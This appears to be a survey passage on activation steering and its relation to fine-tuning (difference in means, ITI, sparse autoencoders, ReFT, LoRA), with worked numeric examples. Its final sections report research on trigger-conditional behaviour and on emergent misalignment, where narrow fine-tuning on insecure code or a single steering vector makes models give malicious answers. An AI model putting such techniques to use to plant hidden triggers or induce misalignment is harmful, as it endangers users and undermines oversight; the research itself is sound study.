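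Many researchers skip the pairing and subtract the average activation over one group of texts from the average over another. This method, called difference in means or DiffMean, gives the same vector as the formula above when the data is paired. When the data is unpaired, the vector also includes anything else that separates the two groups, such as length, much as fine-tuning also picks up incidental features.

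The next choice is where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with strengths of −1 and 1 and measured the effect on 50 questions that had played no part in building the vector. Layer 13 worked best in the model with 7 billion parameters, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the one with 13 billion. During generation, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt:

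$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ can be negative, which pushes the model away from the behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations have only three numbers, and that an engineer has two polite examples and two rude ones. The polite activations are $(2, 1, 4)$ and $(4, 1, 2)$, with an average of $(3, 1, 3)$. The rude ones are $(0, 3, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 1)$, with an average of $(1, 2, 1)$. The steering vector is

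$$v = (3,1,3) - (1,2,1) = (2,-1,2)$$

The vector $v$ has length $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$. To measure how far an activation lies along $v$, the engineer takes their dot product and divides by 3. Both polite examples score 3.67, and the rude ones score −0.33 and 1.67.

Now the model processes a new token and computes $h = (2, 2, -1)$, which scores 0. With a strength of 1, the edit gives $(4, 1, 1)$, which scores 3, close to the polite examples. With a strength of 2, it gives $(6, 0, 3)$, which scores 6. No example in the data scores that high, so the later layers may not handle such an activation well.

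### Choosing the layer and the strength

Engineers often steer at a middle layer, but this can fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether a simple measurement could predict the right layer. Billa applied the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with how well difference in means could steer that concept (0.86 to 0.91 on five models).

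On the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, this accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of task that Billa examined layer by layer, including arithmetic and geography. Steering at the middle layer did not change which city the model named, while steering at layer 22 changed "London" to "Paris". The middle of the network already contained the information, since a small nonlinear network could extract the correct answer from layer 15 more than 70% of the time, but it was not in a form that a difference vector could use. In another model, steering at the middle layer worked well for refusal. Billa measured only single-token answers, so his results apply more to facts than to broad traits such as politeness.

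*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also reports that the best layer depends heavily on the concept, and that testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would have worked at another. The method is to find layers where the difference vectors from individual pairs agree with each other. Agreement is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the worked example, the difference between the polite and rude activations is $(2,-2,3)$ for the first pair and $(2,0,1)$ for the second, and the cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.76.

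In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model and found the same sign of success across behaviours as across layers. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. For some inputs, steering had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Changing the format of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a poor prompt format is probably not the main cause of the unreliability. Braun suspects that a single straight line is too simple to represent some behaviours.

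Steering strength also needs tuning. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. They proved that as the strength increases, the probability of most tokens first rises and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it, so there is a range in which the target tokens become more likely while the unrelated ones become less likely. Beyond that range, almost all the probability goes to a few tokens, and the text degenerates. The simplified model leaves out a great deal, but they checked its predictions on eleven language models. They also found that the peaks come at different strengths for different inputs, so no single strength is best for every input.

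In practice, engineers choose the layer and steering strength by testing different settings. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* describes a typical search over two layers and whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, in which the model answered five questions at each setting. The researchers kept the setting that produced the strongest trait among those with an average coherence score of at least 75. They then tried strengths up to 0.5 above and below the chosen strength, in steps of 0.1.

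A strength that suits one layer may be far too large or too small at another, because the length of the activations varies with depth and between models. Xenos and colleagues therefore express the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

In the worked example, $h = (2,2,-1)$ has length 3, so a relative strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 1.5, which is half of $v$.

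### Other ways to find a direction

Inference-time intervention (ITI) works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to make the model LLaMA-7B more truthful. They took questions with true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and trained a separate linear probe on the output of every head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers kept the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setting, and shifted the output $z$ of each one:

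$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction for that head and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta$, so a strength of 15 shifts the activations by 15 standard deviations. Stronger shifts helped up to a point and then hurt, partly because the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

Li and colleagues then compared several choices for $\theta$, tuning the strength for each. Their score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot do well by declining to answer. The unaltered model scored 30.5%, random directions 31.2%, the probe weights 34.8%, and the difference in means 42.3%. The direction that best separated true answers from false ones was therefore fairly poor for steering. This is likely because a probe only has to separate the two groups, whereas the difference in means points from the average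 false activation toward the average truthful one.

The choice of heads also mattered, since shifting all of them gave a score of only 35.4%. For one head, the researchers also trained a second probe, constrained to be perpendicular to the first, and it still did better than chance. Truthfulness in that head therefore takes up more than one direction, which is a reason to consider higher-rank edits.

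Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of open-ended concepts, included a version that uses only the positive examples. This version can go wrong, as it does in the worked example. The two polite activations differ only along $(1, 0, -1)$, so PCA would choose that direction, which is perpendicular to the steering vector $(2,-1,2)$. Other versions apply PCA to differences between activations. If each difference comes from a well-matched pair, the result is often close to the difference in means.

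A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a whole dictionary of directions at once, because it learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Each feature $j$ has one vector for detection and another for rebuilding:

$$a_j = \sigma\!\left(w_j^{\text{enc}}\cdot h + b_j\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, w_j^{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula, in which $\sigma$ is now a nonlinear function, measures how active the feature is. The second is for steering with it, in the same way as with any other steering vector. Clamping instead fixes the feature at a chosen value $c$ by adding $(c - a_j)\,w_j^{\text{dec}}$. SAE training uses no labels, so what each feature stands for has to be worked out afterwards, usually by a language model that writes a description. Wu and colleagues also tried picking the feature whose activity best separates labelled examples.

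The remaining approach is to train the vector itself. The engineer freezes the model, adds a vector $w$ to the activations and uses gradient descent to make the example answers more likely:

$$\min_w \; -\sum_{t}\log p\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + w\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the example answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that only one vector is trained. Difference in means measures how activations differ between two sets of texts. Training instead finds the vector that, when added to the activations, best makes the model reproduce the example answers, even if that vector resembles no natural activation.

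All but the last two methods in the table need only forward passes through the language model, and an engineer can run these once and save the results.

| Way of finding the edit | Passes through the language model | What gradient descent trains |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, including CAA | Forward only | Nothing |
| Principal components | Forward only | Nothing |
| Linear probe | Forward only | A small classifier on saved activations |
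| ITI | Forward only | One small classifier for each head |
| SAE feature | Forward only | A large separate network on saved activations |
| Trained vector | Forward and backward | The vector |
| Representation fine-tuning | Forward and backward | Small matrices that compute the edit |

An SAE is expensive to train, but many users can share it, and Wu and colleagues used ones that were already public.

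### Edits that depend on the input

A fixed vector gives every activation the same push, including those that already show the behaviour. One remedy is to measure the activation first. To remove a trait, an engineer can subtract only as much of the direction as is present:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

In the worked example, the activation $(4,1,1)$ has $v \cdot h = 9$, so the edit subtracts one $v$ and gives $(2,2,-1)$. The edit leaves the activation $(2,2,-1)$ unchanged because its dot product with $v$ is zero. Some other edits do not add a multiple of a vector. Angular steering, for example, rotates the activation within a fixed plane, and the engineer sets an angle instead of a strength.

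Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, scale individual entries of the activation. Their method, AUSteer, checks how often each entry is higher in the positive example of a pair than in the negative one. It selects at most 100 of the most consistent entries and multiplies them:

$$\hat{x}_i = (1+\gamma_i)\,x_i$$

If an entry is higher in 90% of the pairs and the overall strength is 0.5, then $\gamma_i$ is 0.45. A value of 2 becomes 2.9 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.29. This is the same operation as IA3's rescaling, except that AUSteer gets its multipliers by counting instead of training them. Scaling also moves a negative entry further down, even when the behaviour goes with higher values.

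Feng and colleagues chose this design because the entries of one activation can have opposite effects. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the unaltered model scored 70.52%. Steering all 128 entries of one attention head with an earlier method raised the score to 73.70%, and steering a single entry raised it to 74.53%. They found that entry by trying 32 entries, so its small lead may be partly due to chance. Still, steering some of the other entries lowered the score.

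Other methods keep a fixed direction and vary only its strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes CAST, which switches steering on or off depending on the input, and DSAS, which uses a probe's output instead of a switch so that steering can be partial. The paper also introduces CLAS, which trains a linear function to compute the strength from the activation at each layer and token.

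### Representation fine-tuning

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) goes further and trains the whole edit, including how it depends on the input. *ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention as a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l\rangle$. The function $\Phi$ takes an activation and returns a new one, $P$ is the set of token positions where it applies, and $l$ is the layer:

$$h_p^{(l)} \leftarrow \begin{cases}\Phi\big(h_p^{(l)}\big) & \text{if } p \in P\\ h_p^{(l)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

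A ReFT method is a set of such interventions, and two interventions at the same layer cannot share a position. This definition covers most of the methods above. CAA, for example, is an intervention whose function adds a fixed vector.

The main version is low-rank linear subspace ReFT, or LoReFT:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top\left(Wh + b - Rh\right)$$

The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ are directions in activation space, perpendicular to each other and of length 1, so $Rh$ gives the activation's current position along those directions. The term $Wh + b$, with a trained matrix $W$ and a trained vector $b$, computes the position the activation should have instead. Subtracting $Rh$ from $Wh + b$ gives the required change along each direction, and $R^\top$ turns those $r$ numbers into a vector of full width.

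After the edit, the activation's position along the chosen directions is exactly $Wh + b$, because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix:

$$R\,\Phi(h) = Rh + RR^\top(Wh + b - Rh) = Wh + b$$

LoReFT replaces an activation's values along certain directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The idea comes from experiments in which researchers study how a model works by running it on one input and overwriting part of an activation with values from another input. LoReFT learns the replacement values, so it doesn't need a second input.

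The three-dimensional example shows how LoReFT differs from a steering vector. Suppose the rank is 1 and training has produced $R = (\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, which is the earlier vector scaled to length 1, with $W = (0,1,0)$ and $b = 1$. For $h = (2,2,-1)$, the current position is $Rh = 0$ and the target is $Wh + b = 3$, so LoReFT moves the activation by 3 units to $(4,1,1)$, just as the steering vector did. If the activation starts at $(4,1,1)$ instead, the current position is 3 and the target is 2, so LoReFT moves it back by 1 unit, whereas the steering vector would move it another 3 units forward.

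Simpler edits are special cases of LoReFT. If $W = R$, the formula reduces to $h + R^\top b$, which adds the same vector to every activation. If $W$ and $b$ are both zero, LoReFT removes the activation's component along the chosen directions.

The paper also introduces DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and no longer requires perpendicular rows:

$$\Phi(h) = h + W_2^\top\left(W_1h + b\right)$$

This trains faster. It has nearly the same form as LoRA but acts directly on activations.

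Both versions are trained with the language-modelling loss while the model's weights stay frozen. The engineer chooses the rank, the layers and the positions to edit, typically the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. These edits influence the answer because later tokens attend to the edited positions. The extra computation at run time does not grow with prompt length, whereas CAA has to add its vector at every new token. However, *ReFT* suggests that the effect of editing only the prompt may weaken as the answer gets longer.

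In a model of width 4,096, one steering vector has 4,096 numbers. A rank-4 LoReFT or DiReFT edit has 32,772, with $4 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}384$ in $R$, another 16,384 in $W$ and 4 in $b$. If every layer of a 32-layer model has its own edit, these edits have 1,048,704 numbers in total, and more if different positions get different edits.

LoRA at rank 4 on a single square matrix of width 4,096 has 32,768 parameters, only 4 fewer than a LoReFT edit of the same rank and width. *ReFT* nevertheless reports using 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. Since the two kinds of edit are almost the same size at equal rank, the saving must come from using lower ranks and editing fewer places.

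### Which family ReFT belongs to

ReFT edits activations like steering methods but is trained like PEFT methods. *ReFT* presents the method as a drop-in replacement for PEFT and tests it against LoRA and adapters. The paper does not classify ReFT as PEFT, on the grounds that PEFT methods change the computation for every token, while ReFT can change it for only a few. It therefore classifies an earlier method, which rescales and shifts the activations at every position, as a kind of adapter. This distinction does not reliably separate PEFT from steering, since many steering vectors also act at every token.

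Later papers disagree about whether ReFT is steering or fine-tuning. Ostermann and colleagues count it as steering. Hsu and colleagues group it with LoRA as fine-tuning and apply DiReFT at every token, which removes the feature that the *ReFT* paper used to distinguish ReFT from LoRA. Wu and colleagues list LoReFT as parameter-efficient fine-tuning but treat ReFT-r1, their own rank-1 variant, as a representation method.

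These labels can change a study's conclusion. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning steers better than most representation methods, and they classify LoReFT as fine-tuning. Ostermann and colleagues classify it as steering, so under their labels a good result for LoReFT would be evidence for steering instead.

The comparisons from here on therefore separate three groups of methods. Computed vectors come from a model's activations without training on its output, and include difference in means, principal components, probe directions and SAE features. Trained vectors are also fixed, but gradient descent finds them by training on the model's output. Trained low-rank edits, such as LoReFT and DiReFT, compute a different change for each activation. Methods that mix these, such as CLAS, which trains the strength of a computed direction, are mentioned separately.

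## When a weight update and an activation edit are the same change

Some changes are fine-tuning and steering at once, because the weight update and the activation edit are the same computation. The simplest case is a linear layer, which computes $Wh + b$. If an engineer adds a steering vector $v$ to the layer's output with strength $\alpha$, then

$$(Wh + b) + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

The right-hand side is the same layer with a different bias. The engineer could store $b + \alpha v$ in place of $b$, delete the steering code and get the same outputs. Many language models have no biases in these layers, so $b$ is zero and steering adds a bias of $\alpha v$.

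The last matrix of an MLP usually writes straight into the residual stream, so adding a vector to the stream after layer 15 is also the same as giving that matrix in layer 15 a new bias. But a bias acts on every token, so the two are equal only if the engineer adds the vector at every token with the same strength. CAA does not meet this condition, because it does not add the vector at the tokens of the user's prompt.

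A weight update works differently, because the layer multiplies it by the input:

$$(W + \Delta W)h + b = (Wh + b) + \Delta W h$$

The added vector is $\Delta W h$, which varies with $h$. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds of change into one formula:

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

The multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of each change. The table applies the formula to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

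| Method | Part of the layer that changes | Vector added to the output | Numbers to learn or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the layer | Weights and bias | $m(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$ | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA at rank 1 | Weights | $m\,BAh$ | 8,192 |
| Steering vector | Bias | $m\,\Delta b$ | 4,096 |

The multiplier also makes weight updates adjustable. An engineer can run a LoRA update at half or twice its trained strength, just as with a steering vector. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that models respond to the multiplier in similar ways for all three methods.

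### Rank-1 LoRA as steering with a variable strength

At rank 1, LoRA's matrix $B$ is a single column $u$ and its matrix $A$ is a single row $a$. Leaving out the constant $\alpha/r$, the update adds

$$BAh = (a \cdot h)\,u$$

This is a steering vector $u$ with strength $a \cdot h$. Training fixes the direction, and each input sets its own strength.

Suppose $u$ is the politeness vector from the earlier example, $(2,-1,2)$, and $a = (0, \tfrac12, 0)$. For the input $(2,2,-1)$, the strength is 1, so the update adds $(2,-1,2)$. For $(4,1,1)$, the strength is 0.5, so the update adds $(1,-0.5,1)$. For $(1,-2,3)$, the strength is −1, so the update pushes the output away from politeness.

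If every input had a second entry between 1.9 and 2.1, the strength would always be between 0.95 and 1.05, and the update would be almost a fixed vector. More generally, if $\mu$ is the average input, then

$$\Delta W h = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (h - \mu)$$

The first term is a fixed steering vector, and the second varies from token to token. Only measurements on trained models can show which term matters more.

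Prompting also changes activations, and it does so unevenly. The researchers behind *Steer Like the LLM* took answers that a model had written under a steering prompt and computed the activations for the same answers with and without that prompt. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. They imitate this with the edit

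$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

$\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so the edit is close to a rank-1 LoRA update whose strength can't go below zero. A fixed vector can't reproduce such a pattern at the layer where it acts.

### Comparing steering and fine-tuning in a gated MLP

A vector added before an MLP passes through a nonlinear function, so the simple bias argument no longer applies. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, handled this case by considering only small changes. They used the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

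$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h, \qquad a_u = W_u h$$

The matrix $W_u$ computes a set of inner activations, $W_g$ and the nonlinear function $\phi$ compute a multiplier for each one, and $W_d$ maps the products back to the width of the residual stream.

First suppose that an engineer steers before the MLP, so that $h$ becomes $h + \Delta h$. Then $a_g$ changes by $W_g\Delta h$ and $a_u$ by $W_u\Delta h$. The product rule of calculus gives the change in $m$, ignoring terms in which two small changes multiply each other. The output changes by

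$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} \approx W_d\Big[(\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u)\odot(W_g\Delta h) + \phi(a_g)\odot(W_u\Delta h)\Big]$$

Fine-tuning keeps this $h$ and changes the three matrices:

$$\Delta_{\text{FT}} \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\Big[(\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u)\odot(\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g)\odot(\Delta W_u\,h)\Big]$$

The expressions in brackets have the same form and are equal if $W_g\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. The remaining term, $(\Delta W_d)m$, comes from changing the MLP's last matrix, $W_d$. It has no counterpart in the steering formula because an edit before the MLP leaves that matrix unchanged. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can account for updates that steering before it cannot.

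*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier account of the same work by Adila and Cooper, gives a more exact condition. Steering before the MLP can reproduce $(\Delta W_d)m$ only if, at every token, some $\Delta h$ changes the output by that vector. The condition often holds for a single token, because $W_d$ usually has more columns than rows and can produce outputs in every direction, but each token needs a different edit, which is the harder problem.

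For example, in one dimension, with all three matrices equal to 1 and $\phi$ left out, the MLP computes $h^2$. Raising $W_d$ to 1.1 changes the output at $h = 2$ from 4 to 4.4, and steering the input from 2 to 2.1 gives almost the same result, 4.41. At $h = 4$, however, the new weight gives 17.6, while adding 0.1 to the input gives only 16.81. Adding 0.2 gives 17.64, so in this example the edit has to grow in proportion to the input to match the weight update.

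The match also fails when the changes are large. If $W_d$ rises to 2, the output at $h = 2$ is 8, but the edit from the first-order formula, which adds 1 to the input, gives 9. Adila and colleagues list this among the limits of their theory.

### Editing after the whole block

Steering after the MLP avoids the nonlinear function and can, in principle, add whatever change the fine-tuned MLP would make. But fine-tuning also changes attention, and attention's output reaches the residual stream without passing through the MLP. The output of a whole block, meaning one layer with its attention and MLP, is

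$$h + \mathrm{Attn}(h) + \mathrm{GLU}\big(h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)\big)$$

An engineer can edit the MLP's output before the block adds it to the residual stream, or edit the sum afterwards. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect in either place, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The place matters only if the edit depends on the activation. An edit before the addition can depend only on the MLP's output, while an edit after it can depend on the whole stream. If $W_d = 0$, for example, the MLP's output is always zero, so an edit before the addition becomes a fixed vector, but an edit after it can still vary with $h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)$.

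Adila and colleagues support this argument by measuring a Llama model, where the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. This shows that the rest of the stream is substantial, but it doesn't show how much of the change from fine-tuning happens there.

Moving the edit after the block can also lose something, because the MLP's output is now mixed with the rest of the stream. Let $X$ hold the MLP's outputs for a set of tokens, $Y$ the vectors that the block adds them to, and $A_p$ a linear edit that acts on $X$ alone. Adila and colleagues prove that the best linear edit $A$ after the block has the relative error

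$$\min_A \frac{\lVert A(X+Y) - A_pX\rVert^2}{\lVert A_pX\rVert^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

$\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th component of the wanted edit, and $\theta_i$ measures how far that component's pattern across tokens lies from the patterns available in the block's output. If the edit has two components with $\sigma^2$ of 9 and 1, the error is 10% when only the smaller one is completely unavailable and 90% when only the larger one is.

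Their method puts this edit after every block:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$$

If the nonlinear function $\phi$ is removed, this edit is DiReFT without its bias. With $\phi$, it has almost the same formula as the adapters of Houlsby and colleagues, a standard example of PEFT. The method came close to full fine-tuning in accuracy, but Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not separate the benefit of editing after the block from that of editing every layer.

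LoReFT has an exact counterpart among weight updates as well. Adila and Cooper apply it to the MLP's output $y = W_dm$, where it adds

$$R^\top(Wy + b - Ry) = (R^\top W - R^\top R)\,W_d\,m + R^\top b$$

The first term is an update to $W_d$ of rank at most $r$, and the second is a new bias. An engineer who applies LoReFT here at every token can therefore merge it into the model, as with LoRA. The usual version cannot be merged because it edits only some tokens of the prompt.

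### A change that needs both

Adila and colleagues also show that a weight update and an activation edit can do more together than either can alone. In their example, a block adds an MLP's output $F(x)$ to its input $x$, and both lie along the first axis of a two-dimensional space. The function is $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the original block gives $(x + F(x),\, 0)$. The possible changes are

$$\begin{aligned}
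\text{weight update:}\quad & \big(x + p_1F(x),\; p_2F(x)\big)\\
\text{edit after the block:}\quad & \big(q_1(x+F(x)),\; q_2(x+F(x))\big)\\
\text{both:}\quad & \big(s_1x + s_2F(x),\; 0\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The weight update cannot rescale $x$, which bypasses the MLP. The edit receives only the sum and has to treat its two parts alike.

Suppose we want the output $(2x, 0)$. At $x = 1$ the original block gives the correct first entry, 2. At $x = -1$ it gives −1, because $F(-1) = 0$, but the target is −2. A weight update alone fails because it does nothing at $x = -1$. An edit alone fails because it would have to multiply the sum by 1 at $x = 1$ and by 2 at $x = -1$. Using both works, because the weight update can remove $F$ and leave $x$, which the edit then doubles.

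The example depends on the MLP having only one unit. With a second unit that computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the weight update alone could reproduce the activation edit, because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Real MLPs have thousands of units, so although the example proves that the two kinds of change can differ, they may not differ much in practice.

All of this theory treats each layer separately. If an edit reproduces the fine-tuned model's activations exactly at every layer, the final output must also match. An approximate edit leaves a small error at each layer, and later layers can enlarge it. Adila and Cooper note that how much the error grows depends on the size of the later weight matrices, and that layer normalisation helps limit it.

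### Fine-tunes that amount to one vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how much a trained LoRA update varies between inputs. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model must apply what it learned to a different kind of question. In one task, the model learned to pick the risky option in invented scenarios that never labelled that option as risky, and was then asked whether it tended to take risks. In another, it learned distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to say which city it was. A third task used outputs of an unnamed mathematical function.

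The researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA on one matrix in a single layer, which could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. They recorded what it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For almost every pair among these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity was close to 1 or −1, so the update used essentially one direction, even on the unrelated passage. Cosine similarity ignores length, though, so a rank-1 update with varying strength would pass this test as easily as a fixed vector.

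The researchers therefore extracted the direction, gave it a fixed length and added it to the original model. On the function $3x + 2$, the extracted vectors worked about as well as LoRA in early layers, but they were less consistent and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch matched or exceeded LoRA on all three tasks. For the cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so the edit's dependence on the input came partly from their choice of tokens.

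These results come from the single layer that worked best for each task. LoRA almost completely failed the cities and functions tests when applied to every layer, so the finding may not hold for LoRA as engineers usually use it.

In a fourth task, the model had to choose the risky option when a trigger phrase was present and the safe option otherwise. A fixed vector at the last token achieved nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind, which was surprising because the task seems to need an edit that depends on the input. The researchers tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that they find a match only when the trigger is present. Resetting the queries to their original values in all layers removed the effect. A constant edit can therefore have a conditional effect, because later layers respond to it differently in different contexts.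 Neither LoRA nor the vector enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, which was the actual test of generalisation.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this work to other models and tasks. They fine-tuned models to take risks, write insecure code or trick a player into saying a chosen word, then asked them about these habits. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit. The extracted vector is the first principal component of what the rank-1 LoRA added.

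| Task | Large LoRA in all layers | Rank-1 LoRA in one layer | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

One vector recovered nearly all of the rank-1 LoRA's effect, but the larger LoRA did better on the word game, the most complicated task. Many questions called for one-word answers, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code, and a single direction can easily change those. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and each had little effect on the other task. A separate vector could therefore represent each fine-tune, but no common vector represented self-awareness.

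### One trained vector per layer

Mathematics is a harder test, because the model has to write a whole solution. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trained vector to the residual stream after each layer, which is equivalent to training one bias per layer. They compared this with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers in all three cases. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems from the dataset used for training, averaged over eight answers to each problem. MATH is harder than GSM8K.

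| Model | Dataset | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
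| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors achieved most of the gain from full fine-tuning in every row. In six of the eight rows they scored 1.6 to 6.6 points below full fine-tuning, and LoRA came closer in five of those six. An update that depends on the input therefore seems to help, although the vectors also had fewer trained parameters than LoRA.

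The near-zero scores before training exaggerate how much the models learned. The reward required the answer in a marked box, so a model that solved a problem but omitted the box scored zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, started at 66% on GSM8K, while the base Llama started at 1%.

Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that the models could already reason and that the vectors strengthened this ability. They reach this conclusion by assuming that a vector can only amplify what is already in the model. The experiment is consistent with that assumption but does not test it.

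### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most closely studied case of a fine-tune that may reduce to one direction. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions (as reported in Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). A single general direction for misalignment would explain why such narrow training has broad effects.

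Several results on emergent misalignment support this idea. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that one rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause it. Such an adapter can add only one direction where it acts. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that fine-tunes on different harmful datasets converge to the same linear representation of misalignment. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes the same broad effect from a vector trained on a single example. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it in the original model by adding the average activation shift that narrow fine-tuning had caused.

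Other results suggest that one direction is only part of the explanation. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* extracted vectors from LoRA adapters in single layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The adapters caused broad misalignment, but the vectors only partly reproduced it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that, whatever the LoRA's rank, about ten principal components accounted for 60–70% of the variance in activations with thousands of dimensions. Some of this variance may be unrelated to misalignment.

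Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce the shared direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA three separate times, once each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each fine-tune, they computed a difference-in-means direction between misaligned and aligned answers and found the five attention heads that moved the original model furthest along it. Three of the five heads were the same in all three fine-tunes.

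They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five heads, as it wrote its answers, with those the original model would have computed. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. In the medical model, more than half the misalignment remained, so other parts of the update must also contribute.

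There is also doubt about how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again, and they found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

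### How narrow the training was

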